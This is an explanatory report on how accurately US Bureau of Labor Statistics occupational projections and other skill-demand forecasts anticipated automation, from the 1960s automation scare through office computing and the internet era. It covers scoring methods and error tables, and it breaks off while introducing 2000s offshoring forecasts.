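# How well forecasts of skill demand anticipated automation, and what AI's coding ability means for education policy

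## What skill-demand forecasts are, how they are made and how they are scored

A skill-demand forecast is an estimate of which jobs and abilities employers will want at some future date. Government agencies, economists, industry associations and consultancies publish such forecasts. The most widely used in the United States come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that also counts the country's jobs, and cover the next ten years. The largest education policy to rely on these forecasts has been the campaign to teach people to code, work that AI systems now also do.

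According to the technical note to the 2025–35 edition of BLS's *Employment Projections*, students, parents, teachers, jobseekers and career counsellors use the projections, and policymakers draw on them when deciding which training to fund and which courses to offer. A student who enrols in a four-year degree spends the time and money long before anyone can know whether the forecast was right. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* states that all comparable projections derive in some way from the agency's own, so its errors tend to reappear in state projections and careers advice.

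Automation is only one of the forces a forecaster has to anticipate. In *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020), Enghin Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, traces the changing mix of American jobs to computers, to foreign competition and offshoring, and to the long decline of manufacturing relative to services. Computers took over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, such as simple calculation and record-keeping. Between 2000 and 2019, all three forces helped reduce the share of workers in production jobs from 8.2 to 6.1 percent. A forecast can therefore correctly predict which jobs will decline but be wrong about the cause.

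### Four kinds of forecast

An *occupational projection* is an estimate of how many people will work in an occupation at a future date, under stated assumptions. It gives a number and a year, so anyone can check it when the year arrives. It is wrong if the occupation's share of the country's jobs turns out clearly different from the projected share. Because the projection depends on assumptions, its publisher can always blame a miss on a recession or a pandemic, so evaluators compare projections with a simple benchmark that was affected by the same events.

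An *automation-risk score* is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that machines could do an occupation's work. It does not estimate whether or when employers will adopt them. *AI exposure* is a looser term for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with, without distinguishing between the two. In August 2026 BLS sorted its 831 detailed occupations into four levels of exposure. Firefighters and dental hygienists are in the lowest, web developers and customer service representatives in the highest. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the agency combined three outside measures of what AI could do in theory with two measures of what people had used it for. It warns that a category does not predict jobs, wages, adoption or replacement. BLS ranked the occupations against one another, so the levels would not change if AI became twice as useful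 in every occupation.

Strictly speaking, employment outcomes cannot prove a risk or exposure score wrong. A fairer test is whether occupations with high scores later grow more slowly than those with low scores. If they do not, the score was no use to students, regardless of what it measured.

Most of these scores start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation involves. The department builds it from extensive interviews with workers. For computer programmers, for instance, O*NET lists the importance of writing, analysing, reviewing and rewriting programs as 86 out of 100. BLS also uses O*NET to attach skill scores to its own projections. Forecasters turn a forecast of jobs into a forecast of skills by projecting employment in each occupation, then looking up the skills that the occupation uses now. If the work within an occupation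 changes over the decade, those skills will be out of date even if the job forecast is exactly right.

A *shortage claim* is a statement that employers will have more openings than there are qualified people to fill them. It needs a forecast of jobs, a forecast of workers, and a reason why pay would not rise enough to close the gap. It is wrong if employers fill the posts without much trouble and pay in the field rises no faster than elsewhere. BLS makes no such claims, because its method assumes that supply and demand balance. Its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* warns readers not to subtract projected growth in jobs from projected growth in the labour force and call the difference a shortage or a surplus, because one counts jobs and the other counts people, and one person can hold two jobs.

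*Employer surveys* ask firms which roles they expect to add or cut and which skills they expect to need. The results reflect the intentions of the firms that replied, which may depend heavily on the current business climate. A manager's view of what the firm will need in five years is itself a forecast, usually an informal one. Testing a survey's accuracy would require going back to the same firms and comparing their hiring with their answers, not surveying different firms a few years later.

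### How BLS builds a projection

BLS starts with the whole economy and works down to individual occupations, using a method that has kept its basic form since the late 1970s. The handbook for BLS's *Employment Projections* divides the method into six steps.

BLS first projects how many people will be available to work. It multiplies the Census Bureau's population projections by participation rates (the proportion of people who have a job or are looking for one), which it extrapolates from past trends for each age, sex, racial and ethnic group. It then enters the resulting labour force into a commercial model of the American economy, which projects gross domestic product (GDP) assuming the economy reaches full employment in the final year. BLS also supplies some of the model's other inputs, including the growth rate of labour productivity.

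BLS next divides GDP into the goods and services that households, firms, governments and foreign customers will buy, and works out how much each industry must produce to supply them. GDP counts only final sales, so this step needs an input-output table, a record of what industries buy from one another. With the table, BLS can count the steel needed to make the cars people buy, for example. BLS then estimates each industry's employment from its output, using equations that relate hours of work to output, to wages relative to prices, and to a time trend that stands in for technological change.

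The last step uses *staffing patterns*, the share of an industry's workers in each occupation. Atalay gives the example of scheduled airlines, where in 2019 flight attendants made up 25.8 percent of workers and pilots, copilots and flight engineers made up 16.1 percent. BLS economists review these shares and decide which to raise or lower, using historical data, news stories, articles and interviews with experts. They look for changes in what an industry produces, who employs the people who do a task, how productive an occupation is, which occupation does a task, and whether a person or a machine does it. To project an occupation's employment, BLS multiplies its projected share of each industry by that industry's projected employment and adds up the results.

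Automation enters this procedure through the time trend in each industry's need for labour and through the judgements about staffing patterns. Only the judgements can account for a technology whose effects do not yet appear in the data. BLS adjusts for new technology only where it finds convincing evidence, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

The BLS projections assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace. If it advanced much faster than in the past, BLS writes, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The projections also assume full employment, so total employment follows from the size of the labour force. The method can therefore show automation moving workers from one occupation to another, but it cannot show automation leaving large numbers of them without work. In one example BLS gives, if AI raised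 productivity by the same amount in every industry, output would be higher but projected employment would not change.

BLS calls its figures "a projection and not a forecast". It uses "forecast" to mean a prediction of what will happen, and "projection" to mean what would follow if its assumptions held, including no major war, no pandemic and no significant change in existing laws. The distinction is fair for an economist but less useful to a seventeen-year-old choosing a degree, who has to act on the number or ignore it. So it seems reasonable to score the projections as predictions, and BLS regularly does so itself.

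### A worked example

Suppose an industry has 100,000 jobs, and 5 percent of them, or 5,000, are for claims processors, an occupation found in no other industry. BLS projects that the industry will grow by 10 percent over the decade, to 110,000 jobs. If the staffing pattern stayed the same, the number of claims processors would rise to 5,500. But the analysts expect software to take over part of the work, so they lower the occupation's share of the industry to 4 percent. The projection is therefore 4,400 jobs, 12 percent fewer than at the start of the decade, even though the industry grows.

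Ten years later the economy has 1,050,000 jobs, as projected, and 4,800 people process claims. The analysts were right that the occupation would shrink, but they missed its size by 400 jobs, about 8 percent of the true figure. That error alone isn't enough to judge whether they did well. Because nobody else publishes independent projections, evaluators compare the analysts' projections with those of *naive models*, crude rules that anyone could apply. *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes the one BLS now uses for occupations, the naive share model, which assumes that each occupation keeps its present share of all jobs. Claims processors had 0.5 percent of jobs at the start, so the model gives them 0.5 percent at the end.

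| | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Gap from actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 4,400 | 0.419% | 0.038 points |
| Naive share model | 5,250 | 0.500% | 0.043 points |
| Actual | 4,800 | 0.457% | |

Expert review of staffing patterns made the projection only 50 jobs more accurate than a rule that can be stated in one line.

*Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) explains why BLS scores shares instead of job counts. A projection has a single target year, and if that year falls in a recession, the job totals will be off for reasons unrelated to the structure of employment. Suppose a slump in the example had cut total employment to 950,000 and claims processors still held 0.457 percent of it. There would be 4,343 of them, and the projection of 4,400 would look almost perfect by luck. The error in shares would be the same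 as before.

### The measures

The simplest measure is the percentage of occupations for which the projection got the direction of change right, growth or decline. In the example, BLS got the direction right and the naive model got it wrong, since a constant share of a growing total means more jobs. This measure favors naive models when total employment rises, because most occupations then grow and a model that predicts growth for every occupation will be right about most of them. In the 1996–2006 round, the constant-share model beat BLS on direction by 67.7 to 66.2 percent but lost on every other measure (Wyatt 2010, *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*).

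The *gap from the naive model* compares errors in shares, added up over all occupations. Stekler and Thomas use a version with the name dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |fᵢ − aᵢ|

Here fᵢ is the projected share of occupation i and aᵢ its actual share. The sum is halved because each job projected in the wrong occupation counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. If the projection in the example was off only for claims processors and the rest of the economy taken as one block, the index is 0.038 percent, which is 400 of the 1,050,000 jobs, the number in the wrong place. BLS's current scorecards don't halve the sum, so its score of 19.6 for detailed occupations in 2014–24, against 21.1 for the naive model, means that about a tenth of all jobs were in a different occupation from the one projected. The sum also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the workforce.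 The same projections score 9.6 over 22 broad groups, because errors inside a group cancel, so sums from different lists of occupations are not comparable.

Economists outside BLS often prefer the *share of variation explained*, or R-squared. It is the proportion of the differences in occupations' growth that a straight line through the projections can account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Atalay found that BLS's projections accounted for about a quarter of these differences between 2010 and 2019. The naive share model always scores zero because it projects the same growth for every occupation. R-squared also works for automation-risk scores, which aren't measured in jobs. But it ignores uniform errors, so a forecaster who overstated every occupation's growth by 20 percentage points could still score 1.

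Older evaluations also give the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the forecast error as a percentage of the actual figure. For the claims processors, it is the 8 percent mentioned above.

### When the direction is right and the advice is wrong

A student can choose an occupation that grows as forecast and still have chosen badly. If an occupation grows by 2 percent over a decade in which total employment rises by 13 percent, a forecast of growth was correct, but the occupation was a poor prospect. The student needs to know whether the occupation will do better than the alternatives, which is harder to project. For 2008–18, BLS reports a 52 percent success rate at identifying the occupations that would outpace the overall economy, where a coin toss would average 50 percent.

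Job growth also doesn't measure a student's chance of getting a job. Most openings come from people who retire or change occupation, so a shrinking occupation can keep hiring. In *Computer Programmers*, BLS projected a 6 percent decline in employment for 2024–34 but about 5,500 openings a year, all to replace workers who leave. Jobs can also become harder to get in an occupation that grows as projected, if the number of graduates trained for it grows faster. BLS's figures don't show this risk because they assume a balanced labour market. BLS also publishes a figure for the final year only, so an occupation that booms for six years and then contracts for four may match its projection but disappoint people who entered in the fifth year.

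Occupation names can also mislead, especially in software. BLS separates *computer programmers* from *software developers*. Programmers write, modify and test code, mostly turning other people's designs into working instructions. Developers analyse what users need and design the software. They must know how to program, but according to BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, writing code "is not their primary responsibility". There were about 1.7 million developer jobs in 2025, against 121,200 programmer jobs in 2024. BLS has projected 10 percent growth for developers over 2025–35, while it expected programmer jobs to decline. In some firms the duties overlap, and BLS expected some of the more skilled programming work to pass from programmers to developers. Such a transfer would appear in the statistics as one occupation shrinking and another growing, even if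 people wrote the same amount of code.

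## 1960s to 2000: the first automation scare and the first official projections

BLS published its first numerical projections in 1960, when many Americans were beginning to blame machines for unemployment. The figures covered only broad groups of occupations. Neal Rosenthal, who ran the BLS office that makes the projections, writes in *The quality of BLS projections* (1999) that analysts still gave their forecasts for individual occupations in words, such as "growth is expected to be slow".

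### The automation scare and the 1966 Commission

The United States was in recession from April 1960 to February 1961. By May 1961 unemployment had reached 7.1 percent, up from 5.0 percent two years earlier. In "The Automation Jobless", a February 1961 *TIME* article quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, experts blamed much of the unemployment on automation. They feared that machines were eliminating factory jobs and starting to replace office workers, and that new industries would hire few unskilled workers. In May President Kennedy asked Congress to fund retraining for several hundred thousand workers.

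In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to study the likely effects of automation over the coming decade. Its fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), attributed much of the loss of particular jobs to technology, but not the high overall unemployment rate.

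The Commission argued that if workers produce more per hour and more people want work, the economy has to produce more each year to keep unemployment steady. It expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 percent a year and output per hour by 2.8 percent, while average working hours fell by 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output therefore had to grow by a little over 4 percent a year. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 percent a year, and the Commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. The Commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", provided that governments kept demand growing.

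The Commission used figures from the expansion that followed the 1964 tax cut to argue that unskilled workers would not be left behind. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue, in which employers hire from the front and reach the least educated only when they need more workers. If machines had made those workers unemployable, extra demand would not have got so many of them hired.

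This was good evidence against the fears of 1961, but it came from a short boom that Vietnam War spending was by then helping to sustain. It is also weak evidence about the distant future, which the Commission did not try to forecast. Five members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency. The loss of particular jobs had plainly caused great hardship. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46 percent in seven years, and the number of farmers and farmworkers had dropped from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964.

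### What the Commission expected by 1975

The Commission thought a ten-year forecast was feasible because new technology spread slowly. Case studies of past inventions suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Most technologies that would matter by 1975 should therefore have been identifiable in 1966.

At the Commission's request, BLS projected employment in 1975, assuming 3 percent unemployment. It expected total employment to rise from 70.4 million in 1964 to 88.7 million, with professional and technical jobs growing by 54 percent and service jobs by about 35 percent. Farm employment would fall by more than 900,000. Demand for less skilled workers would not fall, although their share of all jobs would shrink.

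These projections did well. BLS had projected that total employment would grow by 33 percent from 1960 to 1975, and it grew by 31 percent, even though 1975 was a year of deep recession. Rosenthal reports that professional and technical employment grew by 73 percent, exactly as projected. Clerical employment grew by 57 percent, more than the projected 51 percent, so the experts who told *TIME* that automation would take office jobs were at least fifteen years early. Jobs for operators and labourers grew by 11 percent, less than the projected 18 percent.

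### Skills and schooling

The Commission was much less confident about skills than about jobs. Professional and technical workers had risen from 6.6 percent of employment in 1947 to 12.2 percent in 1964, and white-collar workers had overtaken manual workers. But many manual jobs required great skill, and many clerical and sales jobs required little. The Commission also doubted that employers asked for more schooling because the work had become harder. Far more workers now had high school diplomas, and when jobs were scarce employers used diplomas to choose among applicants, whether or not the work needed them. The Commission wrote that it could not say with confidence whether the demand for educated people was outrunning the supply.

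Its education proposals suited that uncertainty. The Commission wanted high schools to teach most pupils language, mathematics, science, history and the arts, and to leave vocational training until later, because people needed to be adaptable in a changing economy. It wanted employers to teach the specific skills for most jobs at work. It also called for compensatory education for poor children, two free years of public education beyond high school, and training that adults could return to throughout their lives. It recommended expanding the federal retraining programme, which it called "experimental in scale", and cited cost-benefit studies finding that the programme's economic returns alone covered its cost.

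None of these proposals depended on knowing which occupations would grow. The Commission also made clear that education was a limited remedy for unemployment. If the number of jobs stayed the same, training the people at the back of the queue would only move them ahead of others. It therefore paired schooling with public jobs for the long-term unemployed and a guaranteed minimum income for families.

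By the time the report appeared in February 1966, unemployment was 3.8 percent. Half a century later, Conversable Economist judged that the fears of the early 1960s had been unfounded, but that the Commission's concerns were still relevant, partly because public policy had done too little about them.

### The low-skill forecast of the 1980s

In the early 1980s some analysts predicted that technology would create mostly low-skilled jobs. In *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, Bishop and Carter (1991) cite the education researchers Russell Rumberger and Henry Levin, among others, and trace the prediction partly to BLS. In August 1981 BLS projected that machine operators, labourers, farm labourers and service workers would account for 34 percent of job growth between 1978 and 1990, and professional, technical and managerial workers for only 28 percent. If those figures were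 right, schools had little economic reason to prepare many more pupils for skilled work.

John Bishop and Shani Carter, both at Cornell University, compared the projections with what had happened by 1989.

| Occupation group | Projected growth, 1978–90 | Actual growth, 1978–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Professionals | 25.3% | 42.3% |
| Service workers (excluding protective and household) | 36.0% | 24.3% |
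| Machine operators | 14.1% | −10.0% |
| Labourers | 16.9% | −3.9% |
| All occupations | 22.5% | 22.1% |

BLS projected total employment almost exactly but got the mix of occupations badly wrong. Professional, technical and managerial jobs made up 52 percent of the growth, and the low-skilled group 9 percent. BLS had underestimated the number of managers by 3.4 million and overestimated the number of machine operators by 2.2 million. A forecast that technology would reduce the need for skill had relied on these projections, which underestimated the demand for skill.

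BLS's 1981 projections still beat the naive share model, with an average error across the groups of 13.2 percentage points against 20.9. But Bishop and Carter found that if BLS had assumed each group's share of employment would keep changing at its 1972 to 1980 rate, the average error by 1989 would have been 6.5 points, about half as large.

They attributed the difference to a change in method. In the 1970s BLS had started from past trends in staffing patterns, and its errors had been smaller. It then switched to a new, more detailed survey of employers. By 1981 most states had completed only one round of the survey, which was not enough to show a trend. So for most industries BLS assumed that staffing patterns would stay the same, but firms kept hiring proportionately more managers and professionals.

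Bishop and Carter had the advantage of hindsight, and extrapolation was partly lucky. A more careful extrapolation that adjusted for the business cycle had an average error of 8.4 points and also underestimated skilled jobs. Neither extrapolation accounted for how much microcomputers would slow the growth of clerical work, because businesses had bought only about 600,000 of them by 1980, too few to affect the trend.

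BLS never formally evaluated the 1978–90 projections. Rosenthal (1992), in *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment*, explains that the agency had not used them in its careers handbook and that a later set, for 1980–90, gave nearly identical figures for 1990. The evaluation of that later set supports much of Bishop and Carter's case. Professional employment grew by 37 percent against a projected 18 percent, while combined employment of production workers, operators and labourers grew by 1 percent against a projected 18 percent. The figures for managers are evidence against their case, since managerial employment grew by 12 percent against a projected 17 percent.

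The evidence that BLS's 1981 projections were biased against skilled jobs is strong, but the evidence that the bias lasted is weaker because it depends on which survey supplies the actual figures. Bishop and Carter mostly used a survey that asks households what work people do, while BLS uses its survey of employers. Both surveys show the same overestimate of low-skilled jobs in the 1981 projections, measured over 1978–89. Bishop later extended the criticism to the 1984–95 projections, but there the two surveys disagree. Professional, technical and managerial jobs made up 58 percent of growth in the household survey but 38.5 percent in the employer survey, close to the 35.5 percent that BLS had projected.

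### BLS's results to 1990, 1995 and 2000

BLS kept evaluating its projections as each target year arrived. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) reported the last results of the century. The table combines its figures with Rosenthal's and, for total growth in 1970–80, Bishop and Carter's. The average error is the mean absolute percentage error across individual occupations.

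| Period | Total growth, projected | Total growth, actual | Occupations evaluated | Average error | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 33% | 31% | 76 | 20.8% | 84% |
| 1970–80 | 21% | 24% | 64 | 22.4% | 78% |
| 1980–90 | 19% | 20% | 132 | 21.1% | 81% |
| 1984–95 | 15% | 22% | 348 | 24.0% | 72% |
| 1988–2000 | 15.3% | 21.7% | 338 | 23.2% | about 70% |

BLS correctly projected whether employment would grow or shrink for every broad occupational group in the evaluations to 1990 and 1995, and for eight of the nine groups in 1988–2000. The exception was farming, forestry and fishing. BLS expected that group to shrink by 5 percent, but it grew by 14 percent, largely because the agency had redefined the occupations in it. Rosenthal wrote that getting the direction right was "no major feat", since nearly every group was growing.

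The BLS projections underestimated total employment by 7.3 million jobs in 1995 and 7.6 million in 2000. They were also too cautious about growth and decline in individual occupations. Of the 117 evaluated occupations that shrank between 1984 and 1995, BLS had projected a decline for only 37. Between 1988 and 2000, about a third of occupations grew by more than 30 percent, but BLS had projected growth that fast for only 11.5 percent.

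To find the source of its errors, BLS reran its 1984–95 projections in two ways. Combining the actual 1995 size of each industry with the projected staffing patterns left an average error of 7.7 percent, weighted by employment. Combining the actual staffing patterns with the projected industry sizes left an error of 5.6 percent. BLS had therefore made larger mistakes about which workers industries would use than about which industries would grow. Alpert and Auyer found the same for 1988–2000, when staffing patterns were the main source of error for 54 percent of occupations and industry growth for 21 percent. For the rest, the two contributed about equally.

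The BLS analysts' guidelines made large projected changes in staffing patterns unlikely. For the 1984–95 round, a "very significant" change in an occupation's share of an industry meant 20 percent or more. Ten years later, BLS raised the threshold to 50 percent.

### Computers in the office and in programming

The spread of office computers was a good test of the analysts' judgements about staffing patterns. BLS knew it was happening and tried to allow for it.

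| Occupation | 1984–95 projected | 1984–95 actual | 1988–2000 projected | 1988–2000 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 77.6% | 26.9% | 48.1% | 40.9% |
| Systems analysts | 64.4% | 180.8% | 53.3% | 62.2% |
| Computer operators | 45.5% | 11.1% | 29.0% | −12.0% |
| Data-entry keyers | 0.4% | 12.3% | −5.6% | 4.2% |
| Typists and word processors | 3.5% | −28.1% | −6.2% | −51.1% |
| Secretaries | 10.5% | 11.6% | 13.2% | −2.0% |
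| Bank tellers | 5.1% | 9.7% | 4.6% | 6.2% |

(The 1984–95 figures for systems analysts include computer engineers and scientists. The 1988–2000 figures for secretaries exclude legal and medical secretaries.)

Some of the forecasts were very accurate. BLS projected that the number of stenographers would fall by 41 percent between 1984 and 1995, and it fell by 39 percent. It projected a 20.6 percent fall in directory assistance operators between 1988 and 2000, and the actual fall was 20.4 percent. BLS did worse on typists. In 1984 it expected word processors to hold down the number of typists, but it assumed that most offices already had the machines and that the decline would not speed up. By 1995 there were about 290,000 fewer typists than it had projected. In its next round of projections, BLS forecast a 6 percent decline, but half the jobs disappeared.

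Other clerical jobs grew although computers could do part of the work. BLS expected data-entry employment to fall between 1988 and 2000, but it rose slightly. Between 1984 and 1995 the number of bill and account collectors more than doubled, though BLS had projected growth of 28 percent. The number of bank tellers rose in both periods. Clerical and administrative employment as a whole grew by 20.5 percent from 1984 to 1995, about twice the projected rate. BLS had kept that projection low because it expected computers to spread quickly through offices.

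In 1984 BLS projected 782,000 programmers by 1995, but there were 559,000. It had expected better and cheaper computers to spread through every industry and increase demand for programmers. Computers did spread, but BLS overlooked how they would reduce the need for programmers. Computers also became easier to use, and ordinary users, other computer professionals and software took over much of the work that only programmers had done.

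A student who took the 1984 advice and learned to program would not necessarily have done badly, because demand for systems analysts was far greater than BLS had expected. BLS projected that programmers and systems analysts together would hold 1.29 million jobs by 1995. They held 1.42 million, although some of the extra jobs may reflect a new category for computer engineers that BLS introduced in 1989. The forecast was close for computing as a whole but wrong about how the jobs would be divided between the two occupations. The next projection for programmers, to 2000, was only 5 percent too high.

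BLS sometimes overestimated the effect of automation, as Alpert and Auyer found for factory and warehouse jobs between 1988 and 2000. It projected that the number of hand packers would fall by 12 percent, but the number rose by 60 percent. It also expected bar-code readers to slow the hiring of cashiers, whose numbers grew by 42 percent, three times the projected rate. But it overestimated the number of secretaries, stenographers and typists by more than a million.

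Travel agents are an exception to the Commission's rule that any technology important within a decade should already be visible. In 1988 BLS projected that their number would grow 54 percent by 2000 because people were travelling more. Travel did increase, but people began to book their own trips online, and the number of travel agents fell by 6 percent.

### Better methods, no better accuracy

Between 1960 and the mid-1980s, BLS replaced separate judgements about each occupation with a single model of the economy. It also switched from the ten-yearly census to a regular survey of employers, and raised the number of occupations it projected from about 160 to 500. Rosenthal found that accuracy did not improve. The first projections, for 1960–70, were the most accurate for broad occupational groups, and those ending in 1990 and 1995 were the least accurate. The average error for individual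 occupations stayed between 21 and 24 percent.

BLS's accuracy did not improve partly because its later evaluations included many more small occupations, which are harder to project. In the 1984–95 evaluation, the average error was 29 percent for occupations with fewer than 100,000 workers and 12 percent for those with more than 500,000. Revised job definitions also caused errors unrelated to the forecasts, and because of them only 19 percent of the occupations projected for 1980–90 could be evaluated. But neither explanation accounts well for the lack of progress on broad occupational groups, where small occupations matter little.

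The more likely reason is that the new methods improved the parts of the projection that were already good. The labour force projections had always been the most accurate. The weakest part was the judgements about how employers would use new technology, which a larger model or a more frequent survey could not provide. At first the new survey made matters worse because it interrupted the trends analysts had relied on.

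Rosenthal thought BLS could correct its analysts' apparent reluctance to project that an occupation would shrink. The agency changed its procedures after the evaluations of the late 1980s and 1990s, and in its 1996–2006 projections it expected 125 occupations to decline. Rosenthal wrote in 1999 that it was too early to tell whether the changes had made the projections more accurate.

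## 2000 to 2024: how official job projections did in the internet era

By the late 1990s BLS had changed its procedures to make its analysts more willing to project that an occupation would shrink. Finding out whether this worked took a long time, because around 2000 the federal government introduced new classifications of industries and occupations, and evaluators could not match many of the old job titles to the new ones. Wyatt could compare only about half of the occupations in the 1996–2006 round. *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015), which covers the rounds ending in 2006, 2008 and 2010, scores only the labour force, the wider economy and broad industries, not occupations. Later evaluations score occupations again, but there is still a gap for 2000–10, when much of American business moved online.

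### Five scorecards

The table sets out five rounds. The growth figures are for total employment, and the error scores are for detailed occupations.

| Round | Growth projected | Actual growth | Direction right | Error, BLS | Error, naive share model | BLS error smaller by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2006 | 14.0% | 13.8% | 66% of occupations | 7.6 | 8.1 | 6% |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 78% of occupations | 14.5 | 15.8 | 8% |
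| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 78% of occupations | 14.7 | 15.8 | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 77% of groups | 17.1 | 17.8 | 4% |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 86% of groups | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% |

Wyatt's error scores for 1996–2006 are halved and the later ones are not, so only the last column is comparable across all five rounds.

The direction scores count detailed occupations up to 2008–18 and 22 broad groups from 2012–22. Broad groups are easier to get right, so the rise from 78 to 86 percent is not evidence that BLS improved. In the 2014–24 round, BLS predicted the direction correctly for 19 of the 22 groups. A forecaster who predicted growth everywhere would have been right about 18, because only four groups shrank.

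BLS's advantage over the naive model is also small when measured in jobs. Of every 1,000 jobs in 2024, BLS had projected about 98 in the wrong occupation, and the naive model about 106. The naive model came closer than BLS for 42 percent of the 820 occupations evaluated (345). In the previous three rounds, the share was between 39 and 44 percent. So a student who looked up one occupation had roughly a three in five chance that BLS's figure was better than assuming nothing would change.

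In the two most recent rounds, the naive model did slightly better than BLS on occupations that usually require a vocational certificate but no degree. In 2014–24, the naive model's error for these occupations was 0.97, against 1.04 for BLS. Colleges can start and close short vocational courses quickly, so they have more use for a ten-year projection than most, but the BLS projections for these occupations did not help them.

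### Recessions, booms and the pandemic

BLS projections of total employment missed by wide margins in both directions. The projection for 2006–16 was far too high because BLS assumes full employment, and the 2007–09 recession held employment growth to 3.6 percent. The projection for 2008–18 was far too low, which BLS attributes to the unusually long recovery.

The 2000–10 projections show how much the assumed unemployment rate matters. BLS assumed that unemployment in 2010 would be 4.0 percent, the rate at the peak of the boom in 2000, while other government agencies assumed between 4.5 and 5.2 percent. Employment then fell over the decade. Starting with the 2002–12 projections, BLS tied its assumption to the unemployment rate that economists think an economy can sustain without rising inflation.

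After 2012 the errors reversed, and employment grew faster than BLS had projected. For 2012–22, BLS cites faster labour force growth than expected and unusually low unemployment. For 2014–24, it cites the recoveries from the recession and the pandemic. That explanation is incomplete, because a projection that assumes full employment already allows for an ordinary recovery. Employers must also have found more workers than BLS expected.

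Booms and recessions also change the shares of jobs that the error scores compare. The 2006–16 projections started near the peak of the housing boom, and both BLS and the naive model missed construction workers' share by 1.1 percentage points. In 2014–24, with no housing crash, BLS missed it by only 0.03 points. The pandemic cut food service and personal care jobs sharply in 2020, and they had only partly recovered by 2024.

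### How much of the change BLS foresaw

The scorecards also give a rough estimate of how much of the change in each part of the economy BLS anticipated. The naive model assumes that shares stay the same, so its error equals the actual change. Subtracting BLS's error from that change gives the part BLS foresaw, provided that it did not project too much change. The table shows this estimate for six groups in 2014–24.

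| Occupational group | Change in share of all jobs (points) | Part BLS foresaw (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | +0.55 | +0.51 |
| Production | −0.84 | −0.55 |
| Office and administrative support | −2.07 | −0.63 |
| Computer and mathematical | +0.62 | +0.17 |
| Sales | −1.69 | −0.14 |
| Management | +2.11 | −0.06 |

BLS did well on healthcare, where demand depends largely on an ageing population, and reasonably well on factory work, which had been losing share for decades. It foresaw less than a third of the change in office and computing jobs and almost none of the change in sales.

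BLS expected managers' share to fall slightly, but it rose by two points. The naive model beat BLS on managers in all four rounds from 2006–16 to 2014–24. Bishop and Carter had criticised BLS for underestimating managers in 1981, so this error may be long-standing, although changes in how BLS defines and counts managers could account for part of it.

### Tests by economists outside BLS

Atalay's study fills part of the gap for 2000–10. He grouped occupations into about 100 categories and compared the projected growth in each one's share of the workforce with the actual growth. He found that the projections explained 16.3 percent of the variation in growth for 2000–10 and 25.6 percent for 2010–19. The second comparison ends in 2019, a year before the projection's target date, so it leaves out the pandemic. He reports that the projections explain less when the categories are finer.

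BLS is often criticized for underestimating how much the mix of jobs will change. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, concludes that BLS usually gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change by a factor of two to three. Atalay's figures are consistent with an underestimate of about that size. They imply that actual growth rates varied about twice as much across occupations as projected rates did.

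BLS's projections would have been worse if it had doubled all its projected changes. When BLS projected that one occupation would grow 10 points more than another, the actual gap averaged about 11 points in 2010–19 and about 9 in 2000–10. A forecaster who can foresee only part of what will happen should publish figures that vary less than the outcomes do. BLS did not know about most of the change its projections missed, and some of that change went in the opposite direction from the projection.

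Extending past trends is a harder benchmark for BLS to beat than the naive share model. Wyatt projected employment for 1996–2006 by fitting a straight line to each occupation's employment over the previous ten years. These projections put 7.9 percent of jobs in the wrong occupation, compared with 7.6 percent for BLS. Lines drawn through only two years of data misplaced 9.5 and 9.6 percent.

The economist Maxim Massenkoff found a similar result for the job outlooks that BLS published between the 1940s and the 1990s. According to NPR's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), the third of occupations with the best outlooks grew by 57 percent over the next two decades, compared with 12 percent for the third with the worst. Existing trends accounted for much of that accuracy, though the outlooks still did slightly better than the trends alone. A 2026 study of AI and jobs by the AI company Anthropic,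 where Massenkoff now works, describes the official forecasts as adding little to a straight-line extrapolation.

The outlooks were of some use for careers advice. The gap between 57 and 12 percent is large, and a student who followed the outlooks would usually have chosen a growing occupation. But the analysts' particular task is to anticipate technologies that the trends do not yet reflect, and these comparisons suggest that they have added only a little.

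### The offshoring forecasts

In the 2000s many economists expected offshoring to threaten American office jobs, because cheap telecommunications let people do some of the work in India or the Philippines as easily as in Ohio. Alan Blinder (2009) and the team of J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer (2010) used O*NET to score how easily each occupation's work could move abroad. Both studies treated jobs as safe if they required face-to-face contact, like childcare, or had to be done on the spot, like cooking in a diner. Blinder estimated that roughly a quarter of US jobs were at risk.

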